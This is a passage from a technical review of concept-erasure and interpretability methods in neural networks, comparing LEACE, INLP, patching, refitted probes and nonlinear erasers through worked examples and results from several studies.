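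*LIBERTy* tests LEACE only on this dataset because a symptom can be absent, unlike gender or race in its other two datasets. But LEACE doesn't produce absence even when absence is well defined. It moves both class means to the overall mean, so if half the posts mention a headache, it moves a typical post that doesn't mention one halfway towards those that do. The LEACE formula doesn't assume that a value of zero means absence, although *LIBERTy* says it does.

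This mismatch may explain some of the poor scores, because the reference effect comes from a full change from one value to another, and erasure makes a different change. The benchmark gives good reason not to use LEACE to estimate how much adding or removing a symptom would alter a prediction. It is weaker evidence about whether LEACE can detect that a classifier uses a symptom. It also doesn't show that insertion would do better, because none of the methods it tests writes a new value into an activation. The most similar method, asking a language model to rewrite the post with a different symptom, had an average order-faithfulness of 0.47 on the same three classifiers.

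### When an inserted value takes an unused path

Insertion can be misleading too. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction can change the output through a path that the network never uses. Their three-unit network has hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0.

Consider the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines these two units. To patch from a source with x = 1 into a base with x = −1:

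1. The base activation is (−1, 0, −1) and the source activation is (1, 0, 1).
2. Their coordinates along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2.
3. Adding √2·v = (1, 1, 0) to the base activation gives (0, 1, −1).
4. The output is 2·1 − 1 = 1, exactly as if x had been 1.

The network carries x through h₃, which the patch didn't touch, although the patch seems to show that it carries x along v. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the second turned that difference into a change in the output. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

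The error is clearer if we disconnect h₃, so that the output is 2h₂, which is 0 for every input. This network doesn't use x, but the same patch changes its output from 0 to 2. Deleting v also fails, because it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), which changes the output to −x. LEACE moves the activation only along (1, 0, 1), the direction in which the class means differ, so h₂ stays at 0 and the output correctly stays the same. Adding the difference between the class means would also leave h₂ at 0, so the error comes from the choice of direction, not from insertion itself.

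Researchers are most likely to run into this problem when they find a direction by training it to produce the desired change in the output, as distributed alignment search does. The training rewards any direction that works, including one like v. Makelov and colleagues found examples in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must name the right person at the end of a sentence. They also used a check that splits the direction into the part that later computation ignores and the rest, then patches only the rest. This check works in the toy network, where the rest of v is h₂ alone and the effect disappears.

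Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. They also credit the original paper with moving the field forward.

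The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. We can instead describe its first two units by their coordinates along v and along (1, −1, 0)/√2. The coordinate along v then contributes x to the output, the other contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. In this description, v is a working path whose contribution is canceled by another path. The better description depends on whether the original axes are meaningful. They are inside an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, but there is much less reason to prefer any particular set of axes in the residual stream.

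Every real activation of this network lies on the line (x, 0, x), but the patched activation (0, 1, −1) does not, and this warning sign doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The patch took its value along v from a real input but combined it with the rest of the activation in a way that no real input does. Advocates of insertion object that erasure produces activations no input would produce, but a patch along a single direction can do the same. Researchers can check for this by measuring how far patched activations lie from real ones. They can also pair the insertion with an erasure to test whether the network depends on the concept's natural variation.

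## Does deleting one direction remove the concept?

If a concept has two values, deleting one direction can remove everything a linear probe could read, but only if that direction is the difference between the class means, which is also the direction of the covariance c. The best probe usually has a different direction, so deleting that direction may leave much of the concept in place.

### Three edits to the same activations

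In the two-coordinate example from the derivation of LEACE, the class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. Suppose the activations are normally distributed within each class. If a linear score averages −m in one class and m in the other, with standard deviation σ within each, it classifies a share Φ(m/σ) of inputs correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

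Before any edit, the best probe uses the score x₁ − 0.8x₂, which averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other. The score's variance within each class is 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6 and the probe's accuracy is Φ(1.67), or 95%.

**Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −0.8),** leaves only the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1). A fresh probe can use the score 0.8x₁ + x₂, which averages −0.8 in one class and 0.8 in the other. Its variance within a class is 0.64 + 1.28 + 1 = 2.92, so σ is 1.71 and the accuracy is Φ(0.8/1.71) = Φ(0.47), or 68%. The mean squared change is the overall variance of x₁ − 0.8x₂ divided by the squared length of (1, −0.8), which is 1.36/1.64 = 0.83.

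**Deleting the difference in means, (1, 0),** changes the activation to (0, x₂). Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, no probe can do better than guessing. The mean squared change is the overall variance of x₁, which is 2.

**LEACE.** The activation becomes (0.8x₂, x₂), which also depends only on x₂. The mean squared change is 1.36.

| Edit | Accuracy of a fresh linear probe | Mean squared change |
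|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| Delete the probe's direction | 68% | 0.83 |
| Delete the difference in means | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | 50% | 1.36 |

Deleting the probe's direction changes the activations least, but it doesn't erase the concept. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the difference between the class means, and deleting it leaves 62% of the distance between them. If θ is the angle between the deleted direction and the difference in means, deleting a direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the distance, so even a cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves 31%.

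The incomplete edit also adds information about the concept to x₂, which contained none before. After the edit, x₂ becomes x₂ + 0.49(x₁ − 0.8x₂), whose class averages are −0.49 and 0.49, and a probe that reads only this coordinate is 68% accurate. If the later layers read only x₂, they could not have been using the concept before the edit, but their input now depends on it. Their output may therefore change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the original network used the concept.

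### What the oblique projection adds

Deleting the difference in means discards the same information as applying LEACE. In the example, (0, x₂) determines (0.8x₂, x₂), and vice versa. The information lost is the same for every two-class concept, because both edits move an activation only along c and map c to zero. An unpenalised linear probe trained afresh for some other property would therefore do equally well after either edit.

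The network's later layers are not retrained after the edit, though, so the form of the remaining information can affect them. The covariance between x₁ and x₂ is 0.8 before the edit. LEACE keeps it at 0.8, while deleting the difference in means reduces it to zero. If a later layer uses x₁ partly for the information it shares with x₂, the deletion removes that information and may change the output for a reason unrelated to the concept. SAL and LEACE differ in the same way for concepts with more than two classes. Given the same activations, they discard the same information, yet scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B with SAL raised the loss more than twice as much as scrubbing it with LEACE.

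The two edits are the same when the probe's direction is parallel to c. This requires the coordinate along the difference in means to be uncorrelated with every perpendicular coordinate. For any number of classes, the condition in *LEACE* is that the projection Π and the whitening matrix Q commute. Fully whitened activations, as in *MidSteer*, satisfy this condition. Rescaling each coordinate to variance one is not enough, because the coordinates can still be correlated, with a correlation of 0.57 in the example.

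*MidSteer* extends the comparison from removing a concept to swapping its values. Its LEACE-Switch formula subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts, which reverses the sign of the activations' covariance with the concept instead of reducing it to zero. In the example, (x₁, x₂) becomes (1.6x₂ − x₁, x₂). The class means trade places, while within each class both variances stay at 1 and the covariance stays at 0.8, so the edited activations of one class have exactly the distribution of the other. Doubling the ordinary deletion gives (−x₁, x₂). This also swaps the means, but it changes the covariance within each class to −0.8, which neither class has in the original activations. A researcher who prefers inserting a concept to removing it therefore has the same reason to account for the covariance.

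### More than two classes

A projection may have to delete up to k − 1 directions to erase a concept with k classes. Suppose three classes have means (2, 0), (−1, 1.7) and (−1, −1.7). Deleting the first coordinate leaves means of 0, 1.7 and −1.7 on the second, so a probe can still tell the classes apart. Deleting any other single direction would also leave some difference between the means, because they form a triangle.

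Erasing a concept with k classes can require deleting fewer than k − 1 directions. If a network stored bracket depths from 0 to 10 as evenly spaced points on a line, deleting the direction of that line would make the means of all eleven classes equal.

### Choosing the direction in language models

The choice makes a large difference in real activations. When Razdan and Balamurugan removed one direction per trait, newly trained probes recovered much less of the trait after LEACE than after INLP, though the two edits were equally large. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar contrast for correctness in five language models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. Before any edit, a classifier could detect correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting a single direction learned by RLACE, the adversarial method, lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51, while 32 rounds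 of INLP lowered it only to between 0.58 and 0.75.

Deleting RLACE's one direction did more than deleting INLP's 32, probably because RLACE's was close to the difference in means. INLP deletes the directions its probes learn, and here the probes seem to have fitted noise. The GPT-2 probe scored 1.00 on its training data, far above the 0.77 reported before erasure, and deleting its direction lowered the training score only to 0.94.

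*The Confidence Manifold* concludes that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness, but this finding is about outside classifiers. Determining whether the models themselves rely on the direction would require testing their outputs.

### Refitting the probe

A researcher can find out whether a deletion removed a concept by training a new probe on the edited activations. Jiang made this refit check the centre of a study of three artificial tasks:

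- In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- In S₃, each token stands for one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the network reports which of the six possible arrangements has resulted.
- In Dyck-2, the network reads brackets of two types and reports how many are open, from 0 to 10.

For each task, Jiang trained a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which update a running state as they read. Each combination of network and task had four random seeds. All the networks had four layers and activations of 128 numbers. The probes predicted the same labels that the networks had learned to output.

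For the transformer on Dyck-2, a probe at the first layer scored 1.000, and a new probe still scored 1.000 after the first probe's direction was deleted. For Mamba on Parity, the last-layer scores were 0.987 before deletion and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. The other two were Mamba networks trained on Parity, and only one of their scores changed substantially.

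For tasks with more than two labels, Jiang also deleted every direction the probe used, such as all ten for the eleven bracket depths. New probes still recovered the label. Ten directions would have been enough if they had spanned the differences between the class means, but the probe's directions did not.

### Redundancy within one activation

In the two-coordinate example, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%. Jiang's probes lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that the networks stored each label redundantly. To illustrate, Jiang supposes that an activation holds two copies of a label y, so h = (y, y), and that the probe reads only the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers y perfectly. The new probe succeeds whether the later layers read the first copy, in which case the output collapses, or the second, in which case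 the output doesn't change.

Deleting one direction can remove a concept even when the network stores several copies of it. In this example, the difference in means points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction removes both copies. The same is true of a hundred copies. A deletion fails only when its direction weights the copies differently from the difference in means.

Such a mismatch is likely because researchers often rescale each coordinate to variance one before fitting a probe, then divide the weights by the original standard deviations to convert them back, as Jiang did. Suppose the second copy is ten times smaller, so that h = (y, 0.1y). After rescaling, both coordinates are equal, so a penalised probe gives them equal weight. Converting the weights back gives the direction (1, 10), which lies mostly along the smaller copy. Deleting this direction leaves (0.98y, −0.10y), so the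 larger copy is almost intact.

Jiang recognised this risk and compared the variance along each probe direction with the variance along random directions. Most probe directions had tens of times as much variance as the random ones. For a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, the average ratio was only 1.0, so deleting the probe direction barely changed the activations. The model lost 0.02% of its accuracy above chance, but because the edit was so small, this is no evidence about what the model uses.

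### A false negative with a known answer

The probed concepts were the labels the networks had learned to output, so we would expect the networks to use them. This limits what we can learn from the study about properties that a network was never trained to report, but it also makes the experiment a good test of the method. In most of the Parity and S₃ networks, Jiang edited the last layer, after which the label has to be read out to produce an answer. A valid test should therefore show that the network uses the label.

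Deleting the probe's direction often failed this test. Jiang measured the relative loss, which is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that an edit destroys. A loss of 100% means that the network is reduced to guessing. On Parity and S₃, a single deletion caused losses of between 0% and 4.9%. An appendix gives much larger losses on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, for apparently the same kind of edit. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the false negative is uncertain.

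Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 directions, stopping earlier if a new probe fell to chance. The table gives averages over four seeds. Chance is 0.5 for Parity and 0.167 for S₃.

| Task | Network | Directions deleted, of 128 | Fresh probe afterwards | Loss, INLP | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
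| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| S₃ | Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| S₃ | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S₃ | LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| S₃ | GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten rows, INLP destroyed between 0.78 and 0.98 of the accuracy above chance, while random deletions of the same rank destroyed at most 0.039. The size of the edit can't explain this gap, because most of these networks still worked almost perfectly after losing 100 random directions out of 128, which removes 78% of the variance on average. Their accuracy probably held up because the deletion shrank the label's signal without reversing it, and a network's answer depends only on which output score is highest.

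The Dyck-2 results are harder to interpret because INLP reached its limit of 100 directions for every kind of network, and deleting 100 random directions removed between 0.31 and 0.64 of the accuracy above chance. Jiang therefore compared the edits at 32 directions. INLP then removed 0.83 of the transformer's accuracy above chance, 0.56 of Mamba's and 0.67 of Mamba-2's, while random deletions removed less than 0.04. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and GRU, where random deletions removed 0.28 and 0.14.

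### When the erasure is incomplete

Twelve of the fifteen combinations of task and network reached the deletion limit before a new probe fell to chance in every seed. In the LSTM on Parity, for example, a new probe could still predict parity with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions, yet the network had lost nearly all its accuracy above chance. Much of the information was still there in linear form, but the network's fixed readout could no longer use it. By Jiang's own standard, this result shows that the network depended on the particular directions that INLP deleted, not that it needed all the linear information about parity.

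This dependence is still evidence of use. In the (y, y) example, if deleting the first copy ruins the output, the network was using the concept through that copy, even though a second was available. Jiang argues that neither a large loss nor a null result can establish necessity when a refitted probe recovers the concept. A large loss can still support the narrower claim that the network used the concept, provided suitable controls leave the output intact. A null result doesn't rule out use, because the network may have read another copy.

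Jiang ran such controls for the single deletions, using random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting a random direction removed at most 0.004 of the accuracy above chance, while deleting the probe's direction on Dyck-2 removed about a third of the transformer's. The loss therefore came from deleting that particular direction, not from the amount of variance removed.

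Jiang repeated the INLP test on two larger pretrained models after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Deleting up to 256 of their 768 directions lowered the Parity score by 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M. Random deletions lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. But only 4 of the 16 runs across both tasks reached chance. Jiang treats the losses as a lower bound on the loss from complete erasure. That doesn't follow in general, because INLP also deletes information unrelated to the concept, so a complete edit with LEACE might do less damage.

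Jiang also tested the same Mamba model by patching. Replacing the whole activation near the end of the network with one from an input that had a different label moved the output 97.5% of the way to the new label on Parity. The network therefore does use parity, and deleting the probe's direction one layer later had almost no effect because of the direction chosen.

The results also varied widely between seeds. Across four seeds each, the standard deviation was 0.35 for Pythia on Parity and 0.40 for the small Mamba networks, so the averages are rough.

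### The network that kept its accuracy

The result from one of the small Mamba networks trained on Parity seems to contradict the others. The probe fell to chance after INLP removed 23 directions, and a fresh probe scored 0.514, but the network still solved the task. Jiang reports this as the only case in which erasure brought the probe to chance without hurting performance, and doesn't treat it as a special property of Mamba because results varied between seeds.

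The edited layer was the last of the network's four. If, as is usual, only a normalisation step and a linear output layer followed it, the network could do little nonlinear computation after the edit. This weakens the natural explanation that parity survived in a nonlinear form. Normalisation divides an activation by a positive number that reflects its size, which doesn't change the sign of a linear score. So, apart from the effect of constant terms, the network would choose between odd and even by applying a linear rule to the edited activation. If that rule was nearly always right, a good linear classifier existed and the fresh probe missed it.

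This could happen if the remaining signal was very weak. A penalty on large weights discourages a probe from amplifying a weak signal, but the network's accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference between its two output scores, however small that difference is. It would help to test the network's own output layer as a probe on the edited activations. It would also help to measure the network's loss as well as its accuracy, because a much weaker signal would make its correct answers less confident.

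A refitted probe that finds the concept therefore proves that information about it remains, but one that fails may just be a poor probe. A more direct check for linear erasure is to compare the class means after the edit, which requires no training. If the means are equal, the theorem behind LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. As with a refitted probe, the comparison should use activations that were not used to fit the edit.

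### Where to read and where to delete

Deleting even a well-chosen direction can give a misleading result if the researcher does it at the wrong layer. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, where deleting its direction reduced accuracy above chance by 19%. The largest reduction, 30%, came four layers earlier. In Mamba-130M, deleting the direction reduced accuracy above chance by less than 1% at the layer with the best probe and by 46% four layers earlier.

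When several layers have perfect probes, the choice of best layer is arbitrary. Probes on the small Mamba networks scored 1.000 on Dyck-2 at more than one layer, and automatic selection picked the third layer for two seeds and the fourth for the other two. The losses were 0.12 to 0.14 at the third layer and zero at the fourth. Averaging them would make the networks look inconsistent even though only the choice of layer differed. Jiang instead used the earliest layer whose probe was within half a percentage point of the best.

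The probe and the edit must also apply to the same vector. Mamba's code returns each block's output separately from the running sum and adds the two later. An experiment that reads the sum before that addition and edits it afterwards fits a direction to one vector and deletes it from another. Jiang found that these two vectors differed by 31% in relative size in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at its ends.

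### Deleting directions from the edit or from the network

An experiment on steering shows how the effect of a deletion depends on what it is applied to. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added vectors to the activations of four chat models to make them seem more or less willing to take risks. They measured the models' choices in two gambling games and their answers to questionnaires about themselves. They then removed sets of directions in one of two ways:

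1. They projected the directions out of the steering vector before adding it. This tests whether the vector's effect comes from those components.
2. They left the steering vector alone and projected the directions out of the model's activations at every layer and token. This also removes anything that later layers compute along those directions.

One set contained twelve directions for superficial features, such as an instruction to choose a large number or the format of a rating scale. For the kinds of steering vector that had an effect on the questionnaires, removing these directions from the vectors left about 65% of that effect. Removing the same directions from the activations eliminated the effect, while removing twelve random directions left 99% of it.

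The stronger edit also changed the models' answers when there was no steering, so it doesn't show that the steering vectors were mostly superficial. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest it may have disrupted how the models produce a rating. The models could need those directions to express any answer on a scale, whatever concept the answer depends on.

They used orthogonal projections for both edits instead of LEACE. They explain that the first edit changes a single vector rather than a distribution of activations, so LEACE's guarantee of the smallest average change doesn't clearly apply. The second edit acts on a distribution, so LEACE could have reduced the collateral change.

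The researchers also found redundancy among directions. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people kept an average of 72% of their effect on the questionnaires when the researchers removed the directions of other groups of vectors that also affected the questionnaires, one group at a time. When they removed all the other groups' directions together, 7% of the effect remained (95% interval: −11% to 25%). Testing the groups only one at a time would have made each look largely unnecessary.

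## Does an erased concept stay erased?

LEACE equalises the class means of one set of activations, so linear classifiers can no longer predict the concept from them. But the rest of the network is nonlinear and also uses activations that LEACE did not edit. The concept can therefore survive in a nonlinear form, within subgroups of the inputs, or in the activations of other tokens and layers, which later layers can use to rebuild it.

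### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose one coordinate, x, is −1 or 1 for verbs and −3 or 3 for nouns, with both signs equally likely in each class. Both classes have mean zero, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. Yet two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) are enough to recover the class, because their sum is |x|, which is 1 for every verb and 3 for every noun. If an MLP block writes that sum into the residual stream, a linear probe can read the class again one layer later.

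A lot of information about a concept can survive erasure with LEACE. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the final activations of four image models on photographs of celebrities. For each of 85 pairs of attributes, they erased one, aimed to keep the other for a task, and tried to predict the erased one again. On the data used to fit LEACE, logistic regression had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, logistic regression averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, while a small neural network averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

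### Differences within subgroups

The simplest example from He and colleagues uses two independent coin flips, W and Z. The activation is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Even a nonlinear classifier can learn nothing about Z from the activation alone, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

If W and Z are associated, erasing Z overall can force a difference within the groups. Suppose W is a collapsed lung and Z is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the patients with a tube, 80% have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. After erasure, some linear score is still 10 points higher for a collapsed lung, with or without a tube. Since LEACE makes the two tube groups' averages equal, the scores must follow a pattern like this:

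| | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 10 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Tube | −6 | 4 | 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 4 = 2 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube now score 6 points lower, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score who has a tube. The score is also less useful for diagnosis, because a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube now scores only 4 points above a patient with neither, instead of 10.

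The example illustrates the theorem behind TC-LEACE, that activations with linear information about an associated task can't have equal means across the values of Z both overall and within each task group. He et al. prove a similar result for complete erasure, which applies even to a perfect nonlinear eraser. If the activations are fully independent of Z but still carry information about an associated W, they must reveal something about Z once W is known.

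They tested the theorem on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on such images. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone would give 0.886, so comparing the two numbers would reveal no leak beyond the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the better classifier still scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

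Most of this leakage was nonlinear, since logistic regression scored only 0.606 within the diagnosis groups. Part of that 0.606 reflects sampling error, because logistic regression scored 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other when the researchers fitted LEACE to the same activations they tested. TC-LEACE, which equalises the means within each group, reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. On new patients, however, the better classifier still scored 0.767 after TC-LEACE, about the same as after LEACE. The linear leak that the theorem predicts was therefore small, and removing it did little to reduce the nonlinear leak.

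The loss in diagnosis was larger. A linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. As in the example, the drop after LEACE was largest for treated patients. The linear probe's AUROC for telling a collapsed lung from an image with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to 0.61 if the lung had been treated, and from 0.886 to 0.808 if it had not. A nonlinear probe's AUROC fell by only 0.021 overall, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that the nonlinear probe could use.

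He et al. also subtracted the overall difference in means using each patient's true label, which for two classes amounts to the oracle version of LEACE. This made the leak worse. Within the diagnosis groups, a neural network predicted the tube better from the edited activations than from the unedited ones, by 0.066 to 0.142 across three models. The overall difference between patients with and without a tube includes the effect of the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it overcorrects within each group.

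### Reconstruction from other tokens

A linear trace can also cancel out across tokens. Suppose the first token has the value Z on some coordinate and the second has −Z. Their average is always zero, so an eraser fitted to the average has nothing to remove. If an attention head then weights the first token by ¾ and the second by ¼, the result is Z/2, and a linear probe can recover the concept again.

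Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, observed a recovery of this kind in AION-1, a network whose encoder has twelve blocks. For each galaxy, the encoder receives nine numbers, mostly brightness measurements, and an image split into 576 patches. A small trained readout then predicts the galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates its distance. The readout's R², the share of the variation in redshift that its predictions explain, was 0.869 without images and 0.931 with them.

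The concept was spatial extent, a logarithmic measure of how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture. The first test of whether the model uses it involved changing the images. Replacing each galaxy with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the readout's R² to 0.556, and replacing it with a wide blur lowered it to 0.766. The compact blob did the most harm to the most extended fifth of galaxies, where R² was 0.309, compared with 0.671 for the least extended fifth. The wide blur had the opposite pattern, with 0.793 for the most extended fifth and 0.540 for the least. General disruption would be unlikely to produce both patterns. Both replacements also remove details such as spiral arms, but the results are good evidence that the model uses how a galaxy's light is spread.

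They then erased spatial extent after block 1. They fitted LEACE to the average of each galaxy's tokens, applied the edit to every token, and let the remaining blocks run. As a control, they repeated this with an eraser fitted to shuffled values of spatial extent. At each later stage, they trained new linear probes on the token averages. The table gives R² on galaxies not used for fitting.

| Stage | Extent, no edit | Extent, erased | Extent, control | Redshift, no edit | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
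|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output, after the edit | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Block 2, after attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Block 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Block 6 output | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.931 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The erasure worked where the researchers applied it, but a single attention step restored almost all the information the probe could read. The guarantee covered only the token averages, so individual tokens may have kept linear information about extent, as in the example with Z and −Z. Attention may also have used nonlinear information. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell from their probes whether the encoder recomputed the old representation or formed a different one. The recovery also doesn't show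 that later blocks used the restored information.

The redshift results give more evidence about whether the network uses extent. Erasing extent lowered the redshift probe's R² at the end of the encoder by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recovered information did not fully replace what they had erased. The loss is large compared with the benefit of the images, which raise this probe's R² from 0.83 to 0.92.

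Just after block 2's attention, redshift was almost as readable as in the unedited network, but the gap widened gradually over later blocks. Those blocks seem to have improved redshift's readability less than they did in the unedited network, even though a probe could read extent nearly as well as before. They may depend on extent in particular tokens or directions, which a probe fitted to the token average would not detect.

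This is only moderate evidence that the model uses spatial extent. The redshift figures come from newly trained probes, although the model's own readout was available and would have tested its predictions directly. The control is also a poor match for the edit. At block 1, erasing extent immediately lowered the redshift probe's R² by 0.105, while the control lowered it by 0.001. The direction for extent evidently also carried information about redshift, and losing that information may explain some of the final loss. The changed images are stronger evidence that the model uses extent.

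The recovery matters more when erasure has no effect, because later blocks may then have used the rebuilt concept. One response is concept scrubbing, which erases the concept again at every layer. Another is to remove the concept's nonlinear traces as well.

### Erasing nonlinear information

If the activations have the same distribution in every class, no classifier can do better than a constant prediction. Early attempts to achieve this expanded each activation into many nonlinear features and edited those features linearly. In the example with nouns and verbs, adding x² as a feature exposes the difference, since its mean is 1 for verbs and 9 for nouns. A kernel is a function that makes this calculation possible with a very large, even infinite, set of features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* applied RLACE's adversarial game in such feature spaces. The edit hid the concept from classifiers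 that used the same kernel, but not from other nonlinear classifiers.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that a linear edit in a feature space defeats only classifiers that are linear in those features. For example, suppose a feature x is −1 or 1 for verbs, with equal probability. For nouns, x is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, also with equal probability. The means of x and x² are the same for both classes, so a linear edit in these two features has nothing to remove. But x² is always 1 for verbs and either 0 or 4 for nouns, so a classifier that is nonlinear in x and x² can still distinguish them.

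*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compares the classes' whole distributions. Its method, LEOPARD, trains an orthogonal projection to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes, a distance that is zero only if their distributions after projection are identical. Training reduces an estimate of this distance from samples and may not bring it to zero. LEOPARD erased more when a projection based on LEACE had first equalised the class means.

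The projected activation still has its original number of coordinates, so a researcher can put it back into the network. But LEOPARD kept only 150 of 768 dimensions when it hid gender in BERT's representations of biographies. Any effect of such a large edit on the network's output would be as hard to interpret as the effects of INLP.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce the statistical dependence between the activation and the concept. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between nonlinear features of the two. Training also encourages the encoders to preserve dependence on the original activation and, if task labels are available, on those labels. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent, in which case no classifier could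 recover the concept. However, training can't guarantee that HSIC will reach zero.

Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, point out that the result then can't go straight back into the network. Their own method keeps the original dimensions and tries to keep edited activations close to real ones. It repeats these steps:

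1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, and retrain it from scratch every eight rounds.
2. For each activation, find the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions, and reduce the activation's component along it, moving no further than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

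A variant, MANCE++, starts by applying LEACE and removing the largest differences between the classes' covariances. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models and three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety). For each of the 39 combinations, they chose another property to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender, and limited how much accuracy a probe for that property could lose. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a new nonlinear probe for the erased concept was than always guessing the most common label. The number of combinations within the limit is in brackets.

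| Method | At most 1 point lost | At most 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

The figures for Obliviator are uncertain, because another table in the paper lists it as within these limits in only 13 combinations. MANCE++ has no guarantee either, and its scores probably overstate how well it works. The probe was a small network trained for at most 200 steps, and Avitan and colleagues seem to have chosen the best step of each run on the same test data they used for the reported scores.

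The edited activations have the right shape for a running network, but these experiments tested them only with probes. The edit is also much slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes per run on a recent graphics processor compared with a few seconds.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) uses an autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation h into a code, and a decoder reconstructs h from the code and the concept's value. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between code and concept. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, the code can drop it without making the reconstruction worse.

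Their theorem assumes that the concept and everything else, U, together determine the activation, and that U is independent of the concept. It proves that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code keeps all the information in U. However, a code that is independent of the concept is one from which the concept has been completely erased, so the theorem assumes complete erasure instead of proving that training achieves it. Gender and profession also violate the assumption about U, because profession belongs to U and is associated with gender.

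The measured results are still better than those of earlier methods. This table compares them on BERT's representations of biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, trained with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
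| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

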